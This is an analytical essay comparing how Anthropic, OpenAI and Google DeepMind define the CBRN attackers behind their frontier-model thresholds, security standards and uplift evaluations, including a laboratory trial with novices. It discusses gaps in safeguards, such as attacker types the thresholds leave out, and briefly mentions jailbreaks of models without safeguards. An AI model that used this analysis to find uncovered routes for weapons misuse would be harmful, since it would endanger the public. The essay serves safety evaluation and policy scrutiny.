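Google DeepMind's SL2 requirement is weaker than Anthropic's ASL-3, at least on paper. The scope of ASL-3 included organised cybercrime, corporate espionage and some insiders, which all go beyond opportunistic attacks. SL2 is closer to Anthropic's older ASL-2 security standard, which Anthropic described as likely to stop "most opportunistic attackers". Google DeepMind therefore required roughly the same security for a model at its CBRN threshold as Anthropic had required for models below CBRN-3.

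This is a comparison of minimum requirements, and Google DeepMind's protection may have been stronger in practice.

Google DeepMind suggested in its framework that the low-resourced actors who would benefit from the model were unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic argued that the most capable thieves would not benefit much from the model. Both arguments work if the thief is also the user, but neither covers a capable thief who passes the model to a low-resourced actor.

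OpenAI did not publish a list of which types of attacker were in or out of scope. Its framework required protection against "external and internal adversaries" for models with High capability, and set out practices such as multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It also required the company to analyse who might attack it and how.

The system card for ChatGPT agent has one short section on protecting the model's weights. OpenAI wrote there that it used access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, and that it had a team for insider threats. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI worried that someone might steal a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests and so would not need to be jailbroken.

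OpenAI's measures are sensible, and several resemble Anthropic's. But an outsider cannot tell from a list of measures whether OpenAI expected to stop a criminal gang, a trusted engineer or a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's exclusions are easier to criticise because Anthropic published them, but OpenAI may have accepted the same gaps, or worse ones, without saying so.

### From state programmes to expert-backed teams

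By February 2026 Anthropic had stopped describing the stronger attacker mainly as a state. Its *Risk Report* described "moderately resourced threat actors", such as expert-backed teams, who make and use novel chemical or biological weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

CBRN-4 covered only state programmes. Anthropic's new category also covers attackers such as a well-funded terrorist group with its own scientists, but it excludes work on existing weapons, which CBRN-4 included. Anthropic's separate category for known weapons concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources, so a moderately resourced team that wants a known pathogen fits neither category. Similarly, OpenAI had no threshold in 2025 for an expert with a known pathogen.

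Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help "already well-resourced actors" to produce novel weapons, and that it could not help a novice enough to make one. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic thus gave the stronger attackers the higher risk rating, but the only safeguard it listed specifically against them was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. It named classifiers as a possible future measure.

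Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, saying the new version would better track the danger it was concerned about. In June it released Claude Mythos 5 and wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

Both statements can be true. A model might save an expert team a great deal of time on known weapons, or on parts of a new one, without enabling the team to produce something far worse than COVID-19. But the June statement makes it hard to apply the reasoning behind the 2025 security standard to Mythos 5. Anthropic had left the strongest thieves out of scope because it expected its model not to meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A well-resourced group that stole Mythos 5's weights could run the model without its safeguards,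 so Anthropic would need a different reason to exclude these thieves, even if they never shared the weights with anyone.

Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5.1 also falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. By then it had changed its policy again, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had been in effect since 8 July. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all to be below the threshold, but it changed the threshold at least once between February and September. These findings are therefore weak evidence that the distance between its models and the threshold has stayed the same.

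## Would the three definitions pick out the same people?

The three definitions would pick out only partly the same people. All three thresholds count help given to a biology graduate who works alone on modest savings, but they differ on attackers who are richer, more skilled or better organised. The table compares the wording in force when the four models launched. The entries come from the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), except for Google DeepMind's baseline, which comes from the Deep Think model card.

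| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High capability | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | "basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree | "basic relevant technical background" | Not stated |
| Training in the field | "no initial specialized expertise" | Background must be "relevant" | Not stated |
| Money and equipment | "funding", with no amount | Not stated | "low-resourced", undefined |
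| Time | Up to one year | Not stated | Not stated |
| Individual or group | "individuals or groups" | "anyone" | "actor" |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "known biological or chemical threats" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Help that counts | "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon | Creating a threat | Help with "dual-use scientific protocols" |
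| Harm required | No minimum in the threshold | No minimum in the threshold, but the framework is about severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries | "mass casualty event", with no number |
| Baseline | "2023-level online resources" | "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021 | Not using generative AI |

Anthropic's entries on funding, time and expertise come from an appendix that gives the threshold in full. The shorter version in the body of the policy covers only education. With the appendix included, Anthropic's attacker looks quite different from Google DeepMind's, since Anthropic's model assessments assume an attacker with money and Google DeepMind's attacker has little.

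Anthropic's two versions also differ over which steps the model must help with. The short version requires it to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix requires help with only one of obtaining, producing or deploying it. Anthropic presents the appendix as the complete definition, so it should take precedence. Under that definition, a model that helped only with deploying a weapon could cross CBRN-3, but it would not meet OpenAI's wording, which covers only creating a threat.

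The attacker's choice of weapon can matter as much as their background. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological dangers in a "research category", meaning it studies them but has set no High threshold for them. A physics graduate who wanted a radiological device could therefore count under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not under OpenAI's. A chemistry graduate who wanted to poison five people fits the text of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, although both companies wrote their policies with catastrophes in mind. Google DeepMind's threshold excludes that graduate because it refers to a "mass casualty event".

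### Three baselines, three amounts of uplift

An invented example shows how much the baseline can change the result. Suppose a science graduate's chance of completing some essential task is 2% with the tools of 2021, 3% with everything on the 2025 web except generative AI, and 4% with what was online in 2023, including that year's chatbots. A new model raises the chance to 6%.

| Baseline | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Increase |
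|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tools of 2021 | 2% | 6% | 3 times |
| Google DeepMind: no generative AI | 3% | 6% | 2 times |
| Anthropic: 2023, chatbots included | 4% | 6% | 1.5 times |

If each threshold required the model to at least double the graduate's chance, the graduate would count as uplifted for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not for Anthropic. The companies wrote "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" in their published thresholds instead of a number like this, so an outsider could not tell whether a different baseline would have changed the result in a close case.

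Anthropic's row depends on whether its baseline includes the chatbots of 2023. ChatGPT was already public that year, so a literal reading of "online resources" includes it. Other evidence suggests that the baseline excludes chatbots. Anthropic said that its deployment measures target help beyond what is possible without large language models, and the control group in its planning trial had only internet search tools. If the baseline excludes chatbots, the increase in the example would probably be between two and three times, and the graduate would count for all three companies.

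OpenAI measures uplift against a baseline in which the attacker already has "unlimited access" to the older tools. A model might save an attacker with little money the cost of journal subscriptions or expensive software, but OpenAI would not count that saving as uplift.

Anthropic and OpenAI also each tied their baseline to a particular year, whereas Google DeepMind's changes as ordinary tools improve. If someone put a clearer laboratory manual online in 2024 and a chatbot repeated its contents in 2025, the chatbot's user would have gained something compared with 2021 or 2023, but almost nothing compared with a person using a search engine in 2025. Google DeepMind's baseline better isolates what AI contributes, but it becomes harder to apply as AI-written text spreads through search results and web pages.

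A fixed year is difficult to test against because researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2023. Anthropic conceded that its comparison is "hard to make in practice" and said that it included the year to clarify the concept. It wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. The companies' tests were more alike than their definitions suggest. Anthropic's control group searched the web as it stood during the trial, and Google DeepMind's experts compared Deep Think with web searches.

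Anthropic also used a present-day comparison elsewhere in its policy. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, it had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", as Anthropic quoted the requirement. If those tools include rival chatbots, a model could be past the CBRN-3 threshold and still meet this requirement with weak safeguards, because it offered attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The two comparisons measure different gains, but they can coexist because the threshold determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards, while the requirement helps determine whether the safeguards are good enough.

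### Five invented attackers

The following attackers are fictional. Each wants a known biological weapon that could cause mass casualties, so the definitions' differences over weapons and harm do not affect the answers.

- A **biology graduate** has a bachelor's degree and modest savings, and works alone.
- A **computer scientist** has $2 million from selling a software company and has never studied biology.
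- A **virologist** has years of laboratory experience but no budget.
- An **extremist group** has $200,000 and ten members, one of whom spent several years working in a microbiology laboratory.
- A **state laboratory** has government funding and a permanent scientific staff.

In the table, "covered" means that helping the attacker would count towards the threshold, not that the safeguards would stop them. The safeguards can still apply to an "excluded" attacker, because a company that turns on its classifiers screens nearly everyone's questions.

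| Attacker | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High capability | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate | Covered: "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | Covered: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Covered: "low-resourced actor" |
| Computer scientist | Covered: "basic STEM backgrounds", "funding" | Unclear: "relevant" | Excluded: "low-resourced" |
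| Virologist | Excluded: "no initial specialized expertise" | Excluded by "novice", though "anyone" leaves some doubt | Unclear: "low-resourced" |
| Extremist group | Unclear: "groups", but "no initial specialized expertise" | Unclear: "novice" | Unclear: "low-resourced" |
| State laboratory | Excluded: "basic STEM backgrounds" | Excluded: "novice" | Excluded: "low-resourced" |

The three definitions treat the computer scientist differently. This person almost exactly matches the description in Anthropic's appendix, with a technical education, money and no expertise in biology. OpenAI's definition would include them if programming counts as a relevant background, which it might, since some biological design work is done on a computer. Google DeepMind's term "low-resourced", read in its ordinary sense, excludes anyone with $2 million.

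That exclusion may make little practical difference. A model that could guide a rich beginner through the work would probably help a poor one too, and so reach Google DeepMind's threshold anyway. The exception would be a model whose advice is useful only to someone who can afford to follow it.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's wording includes the virologist, because the company did not say whether expertise counts as a resource. Anthropic's wording excludes this person, and OpenAI's almost certainly does too, though OpenAI also prepared safeguards against experts.

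The concern behind both thresholds helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI left experts out. Anthropic wrote that a model at CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people who could cause this sort of damage, and OpenAI expected terror attacks to become more frequent. There are far more science graduates than virologists, so a model that helps graduates adds many more potential attackers. Anthropic's change log gave a similar reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of its security standard. It said that the threat models behind CBRN-3 involve large numbers of users with unguarded access, which one dishonest employee would not necessarily provide.

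The extremist group is the only attacker whose status is unclear under all three definitions. Only Anthropic mentions groups, and none of the definitions includes a way to rate a group's skill. This group is made up of novices if judged by its typical member, but if judged by its most skilled member, it may already have the expertise that Anthropic's appendix rules out. The group's $200,000 is also hard to classify under Google DeepMind's definition, because it is a lot for one person but very little for a weapons programme.

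Anthropic's next threshold, CBRN-4, does not clearly cover the group either. It applies when a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" could use the model to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A group with one experienced laboratory worker is well short of that starting skill level. The group is arguably the most worrying of the five, because it has money, some practical skill and an intention to kill.

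The state laboratory, by contrast, gets the same answer everywhere. The thresholds were all meant for weaker attackers.

Leaving someone out of a definition matters more when that person is more capable than the attacker it describes. Fortune reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's next models might enable people with "no scientific background" to create dangerous agents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions both leave such people out, but this does almost no harm. A model that can help a complete beginner create a dangerous agent can almost certainly help a graduate do the same, and would therefore meet the company's threshold.

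The same reasoning doesn't work for stronger attackers. A model might give the virologist or the extremist group the one piece of help they lacked without bringing an ordinary graduate any closer to an attack. Such a model could make an attack more likely without clearly reaching any of the three thresholds.

### What the companies withheld, and why

Anthropic said it left out the details of its prioritised threat models to avoid "inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". Google DeepMind gave a similar reason, "to prevent misuse", for withholding details of the threat models it used in its evaluations. OpenAI published more of its method, but its summary left out information useful to attackers.

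The case for secrecy is strong where a threat model describes how to carry out an attack. A good threat model identifies where attackers usually fail and where an AI model could help them, and someone planning an attack could use that as a list of questions to ask. It might also show which routes a company watches less closely, and Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against approaches it had not focused on. Even a ranking of weapons by feasibility could encourage someone to try.

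This argument is much weaker for the description of the attacker. Learning that a company assumes a budget of $50,000, a biology degree and two accomplices would not help anyone make a weapon. An attacker might conclude that they fall outside the profile, but this would help them little, because the classifiers respond to what a person asks, not to how much money they have. OpenAI published its criteria for a critical step without listing the steps, so a company can explain some of its reasoning without revealing the dangerous information.

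Anthropic removed material that could enable threat actors from the public version of its safeguards report, but it also removed "proprietary company information" and preliminary analyses. A reader therefore cannot tell why a particular detail is missing.

Secrecy matters most for one of Anthropic's own requirements. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires the company to make "a compelling case" that it has adequately mapped the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the model. One part of the safeguards report matches each requirement to its evidence, but for this requirement Anthropic wrote only that the details "are internal only". The public therefore cannot check the case, though it may well be compelling.

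Anthropic also keeps a confidential list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to apply stronger safeguards. It explained in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", which suggests that the list largely defines CBRN-3 in practice. The five-attacker comparison can test only the published wording. The confidential list might settle whether CBRN-3 covers the extremist group, or might show that the company never considered that case.

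Readers also can't check whether the people in a company's tests resemble the people in its threat model, or whether two companies that both refer to "months" have the same kind of project in mind. They couldn't tell if a company changed its internal profile after seeing a model's results, which is a reason to fix the profile in advance. No evidence suggests that any of the three companies made such a change.

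Confidential review could make up for some of this. Anthropic planned to share its capability list with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. It also committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Deep Think, whose level was undecided at launch, did not clearly meet that condition.

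### Shared advisers and shared tests

All three companies described an attacker who works slowly and needs the model's help many times, but they did not do so entirely independently.

All three companies' accounts mention SecureBio, but in different roles. Anthropic consulted it on threat models and used its Virology Capabilities Test to see how much dangerous material the classifiers would block. SecureBio experts helped review OpenAI's threat model, and eight SecureBio staff tested ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also used 350 of SecureBio's virology questions. Google DeepMind named SecureBio only as the source of a benchmark, an earlier version of the same virology test. It said that "external partners" had helped develop its threat models but did not identify them, so it is unclear whether SecureBio was one of them.

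The Frontier Model Forum, another link between the companies, organised the expert workshop that informed Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic also said that conversations with other companies through the Forum helped it choose which dangers to prioritise. OpenAI named the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when deciding which risks to track. Google DeepMind did not mention the Forum in the Deep Think card, so there is no public evidence that the workshop shaped its description.

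Some of the other test material also overlaps. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used questions about laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI rewrote them so that the model had to write its own answers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but a gap in one of them could mislead several companies at once.

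The companies also read each other's policies. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its framework that its adoption of two kinds of internal report "parallels" Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track.

Overlap reduces the value of agreement. Suppose three equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. Their average is then only as precise as the average of 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation between the companies' judgements, but it is unlikely to be zero.

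The companies also had a common interest in assuming that an attacker would need the model for months. Monitoring, account bans and quick fixes for jailbreaks work better against a slow attacker, so the assumption strengthens the case for releasing a model. The assumption may still be true, but this interest might have led the companies to similar judgements even if they had shared no advisers.

The agreement still has some value. Few people know both biological weapons and AI, so some overlap among the experts consulted was hard to avoid, and it is sensible to ask the best-informed specialists even if a competitor already has. The companies also used different methods. OpenAI broke one type of project into phases, Anthropic relied more on consultation, and Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in several threat models.

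Seven specialists who tested a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent without safeguards gave mixed evidence. They concluded that the real threat comes when "a resourceful novice is willing to persist", which supports the picture of a slow attacker. But they also thought the model might compress days of research into minutes.

SecureBio, which advised two of the companies on their threat models, also found a reason to revisit the assumption that attackers need many separate exchanges with a model. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent and found that they could combine tasks more effectively than with earlier models. A single interaction could cover background knowledge, experimental design, procedures and practical help, which OpenAI reported as a clearer pathway to potential harm. An attacker might still need months in the laboratory, but would need the model for fewer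 of them.

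## Did the tests show what the named attackers could do?

The companies' tests did not show what the named attackers could make. Anthropic and OpenAI each recruited people much like the novices described in their thresholds and had them draft plans or answer questions. Google DeepMind asked experts to estimate what an attacker would gain. None of the companies reported a controlled comparison for a stronger attacker, such as the expert in OpenAI's second pathway, and none reported laboratory results at launch.

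| Who took part | What they did | Version of the model | Closest named attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Wrote an attack plan in up to two days | Claude without safeguards | Probably the graduate in CBRN-3 |
| OpenAI: contractors from STEM fields other than biology | Took two one-hour quizzes | ChatGPT agent, apparently with safeguards | The novice, at the weaker end of the definition |
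| OpenAI: seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists | Tried out tasks for 3 to 5 hours each, then filled in a survey | ChatGPT agent without safeguards | The expert in Pathway 2 |
| Google DeepMind: 15 experts | Explored attack scenarios, then estimated an attacker's gain | Deep Think without its launch safeguards | None, because they were judging on behalf of a low-resourced actor |

### Anthropic's planning trial

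The test closest to Anthropic's threat model is in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The groups with Claude could use its research tools but got no hints about how to use them. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

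| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 1.53 times in the previous round of testing, once Deloitte applied its updated grading.

Anthropic judged these ratios against two thresholds from its threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. That caution was sensible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, which is above the lower threshold.

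No model could have reached the upper mark, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, a term it did not define. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, no model could have reached that mark either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

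It is also unclear how a ratio of plan scores relates to the chance of a successful attack. A plan that scores 63% does not have a 63% chance of working, and every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that the graders counted as a critical failure. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker stand-ins for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill, but it kept similar thresholds to be conservative. In its September post, Anthropic added that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. It contrasted this with a similar 2023 experiment, which found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model.

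Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and called them "novices", but didn't report in the system card what they had studied. The best clue is the jailbreak trial in the safeguards report, whose 24 participants had STEM backgrounds and no biology experience. Anthropic said it had run earlier versions of that trial on previous models, so it probably recruited similar people for both. If so, the novices' education fit CBRN-3 well. They had far less time than the attacker in the threat model, which may have lowered their scores, but they also never had to carry out what they wrote.

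In the jailbreak trial, participants with an unguarded model did significantly better than those with only the internet. This agrees with the main result, although Anthropic did not say whether the two trials shared any participants.

### Tests in which the model stood in for a person

Much of the companies' other evidence did not involve novices. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons for Anthropic, which compared Opus 4's answers with those of people with doctorates in the field. Anthropic treated the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice" and set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

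This method assumes that a novice with the model does as well as the model alone. A novice might do worse by asking the wrong question or accepting a wrong answer, or better by noticing an inconsistency and asking again. Anthropic's reservation was that human grading made the scores unreliable.

Opus 4 appeared more dangerous on two long virology exercises that it completed by itself. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would help rule out ASL-3 and a score above 80% would count as reaching it. On one exercise, Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 83%. On the other, it had a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

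A novice who got five answers from the model would still have to recognise the good one. In the same system card, Anthropic preferred the average score on another test because an attacker could not check which answers were correct. By that reasoning, the virology results overstate what the model offers a novice. They better reflect what it offers an expert, who could pick out the best attempt.

OpenAI also compared its models with 19 scientists who had doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience, using 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored higher than its other models but below the median scientist (42%) and the scientists' consensus (54%). On a separate test of knowledge that people usually pick up by working in the field, all the models scored above the 80th percentile of experts (63%) but below the consensus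 score (80%).

For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added 156 questions based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. Twelve experts with doctorates provided the baseline, and their 80th-percentile score was only 36.4%. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3.

Comparisons like these show whether a model has useful knowledge, but not whether a novice can extract it. They have also become less informative as models improved. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but quickly came close to perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind. A test that nearly every new model passes cannot identify the first one that would help a novice. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average of 22.1% on SecureBio's virology test, and Anthropic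 had released that model under ASL-2.

SecureBio's most striking result for ChatGPT agent came from its World-Class Biology questions, which test expertise that few scientists have. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of 10 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. But SecureBio had picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended mainly on searching the literature. On the whole benchmark, o3 scored 44.1%, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT agent was better at finding obscure publications, which SecureBio wanted to check, but not that it knew nearly three times as much biology. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had.

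Better searching could help both of OpenAI's named attackers. An expert could find a rare paper faster. SecureBio also found that ChatGPT agent was more accurate than earlier models at identifying the most practical ways to cause serious harm, a choice that a novice would find especially hard. Neither finding came from a test with novices.

### What OpenAI's novices did

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven AI companies in *Human uplift trials*. It credited only Anthropic with a trial of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. Its entry for OpenAI was "None", but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card, published the same month, describes a trial with novices. The institute may have finished its comparison before the card came out.

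OpenAI reported the trial as a test of its safeguards, not of what the model could do. Its participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, whereas Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards. OpenAI set two quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one on a plant toxin and one on anthrax, and gave partial credit for incomplete answers. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals.

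| Quiz | Search engines and other resources | The same, plus ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as a gain of 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). It concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have an effect that large, and the scores support this conclusion.

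But a smaller effect would be easy to miss. The gain on the toxin quiz was 5.8 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Judging by the published margins, the true effect could be from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. Later in the card, OpenAI wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which claims more than the trial showed.

The quizzes' subjects also matched OpenAI's threat model poorly. The company had based its account of an attacker's work on a known respiratory virus. Toxins can't spread between people, and anthrax almost never does, so neither quiz covered a weapon that could start a pandemic.

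Anthropic found a large gain and OpenAI found little or none, but the results do not contradict each other. Anthropic's participants had two days with a model that had no safeguards, while OpenAI's had an hour with a product that did. OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or an hour may have been too short for the model to make much difference.

OpenAI's High threshold is about what a model can do, and the company's other capability tests used versions without safeguards where safeguards mattered. To test the threshold on people, OpenAI would have needed to give novices such a version for long enough to use it properly. It reported no such trial for ChatGPT agent, and for GPT-5 it relied on the same two quizzes. Where OpenAI described the education of the people who tested GPT-5 for biological weapons risks, they held doctorates or were studying for them.

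The seven specialists did have access to ChatGPT agent without its safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist's level when explaining procedures or solving problems, but was less reliable when operating software or carrying out a task itself.

The specialists expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Such an undergraduate closely fits OpenAI's definition of a novice, so this opinion counts somewhat against the High label, although the specialists were only predicting how other people would use the model. They were also potential experts of the kind described in Pathway 2, and could have reported how much the model helped them with work they already knew. OpenAI did not publish a comparison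 of their work with and without the model.

### How Anthropic tested for stronger attackers

Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 would not help a state programme involved one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days discussing weapon design with versions of the model without safeguards. Anthropic reported that the specialist found some uplift in at least one place but judged Opus 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been well below the higher threshold.

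One person is a weak substitute for a state's team of experts, who could divide up the problem and check each other's work. The better evidence is that Opus 4 barely improved on its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It averaged 45% on SecureBio's questions about unusual biological engineering, against 41% for the older model, a difference within the margin of error. Both models scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. Some models did well on other tasks by finding published answers, which would be less useful to a team designing something new.

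This is evidence that Opus 4 was not much more useful to experts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether Opus 4 was safe in an expert's hands depends on the earlier judgement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic acknowledged that models can cross a threshold unnoticed through small steps from one to the next, so it did not treat the biological engineering questions as strong evidence.

### Fifteen experts' estimates for Deep Think

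Google DeepMind's model card for Deep Think describes no trial with novices. The company used multiple-choice tests and considered the knowledge they covered necessary but not sufficient for an attack. A low score would therefore be reassuring, but a high score would reveal little about whether the model could enable an attack. Deep Think scored higher than the company's earlier models on every test reported.

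Google DeepMind relied more on its experts. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through chosen scenarios that covered every stage of an attack and what a low-resourced actor would need. In a survey afterward, they estimated that the model would give a motivated attacker substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process, but they disagreed about how likely an attacker was to succeed without the model. The company did not publish the estimates.

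Experts know where real projects tend to fail, so they can do what a quiz can't and distinguish an answer that removes a serious obstacle from one that merely sounds impressive. They can also consider steps that nobody could ethically ask a volunteer to try. The experts' assessment led the company to add safeguards, although more than half of them were internal and readers might suspect them of favouring it.

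Such estimates are least reliable for novices, the people they are supposed to describe. An expert knows which question to ask next and notices when an answer is wrong, and may forget how hard both are for a novice. To estimate a novice's chances, the experts would have had to imagine missing errors in Deep Think's answers that only a specialist would spot.

Their disagreement about the baseline also matters, because experts who agree on the uplift can still expect very different numbers of successful attacks. Suppose one expert thinks an attacker without the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and another thinks it is 1 in 100. If both believe the model triples the chance, both can say it gives "substantial uplift". But the first expects 2 additional successes in every 10,000 attempts, and the second expects 200. There is no record of similar attacks by low-resourced people, with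 and without AI, that could show who is right.

The survey could show that specialists had become worried about parts of the process, which made it well suited to an alert, but it could not measure how much more likely a complete attack had become. This evidence was consistent with Google DeepMind's decision to report the alert while leaving open whether the model had reached the critical level.

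### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Three of the four models launched that summer. The trial appears to be the larger laboratory study that Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum. Its funders, who included the Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

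The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other STEM fields, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. The sample therefore included biology students, who meet both Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions, and people like those in the two companies' own trials. Some participants probably had too little science background to meet either definition.

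Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers and included Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3 and, from 7 August, GPT-5. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave safety training but did not explain the procedures or the equipment.

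Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That difference is far too small to be evidence that AI made people perform worse. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

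The AI group did better by other measures. More of its members grew cells successfully (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although this did not lead to more people finishing.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks to use more of the data, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In their model, the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. These results suggest that AI probably helped a little, and that it is unlikely to have made success on such a task more than about 2.6 times as likely on average.

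This figure applies to a single task, while the companies' thresholds concern a whole project. If a project had three independent tasks and AI made each one 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42), just above Anthropic's 2.8 mark. But the tasks in the trial were not independent, and the trial's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A real weapons project would also have many steps that the trial left out.

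### Why the laboratory trial does not settle the 2025 decisions

The companies had said they could not rule out that their models could significantly help novices. The trial's intervals are too wide to establish either large uplift, which would have supported the companies' precautions, or almost none, which would have suggested that the precautions were unnecessary, at least for laboratory work. The results came out in February 2026, too late for the companies to use when they launched the models.

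People who think the decisions were too cautious can fairly point out that access to unguarded models did not help more novices complete the core tasks. The participants also had help that a real attacker would lack, including a working laboratory and a stock of materials. Some of the tasks were simpler than the real work, and nobody had to combine them into one continuous project. Even the few participants who finished did not show they could make a dangerous virus on their own.

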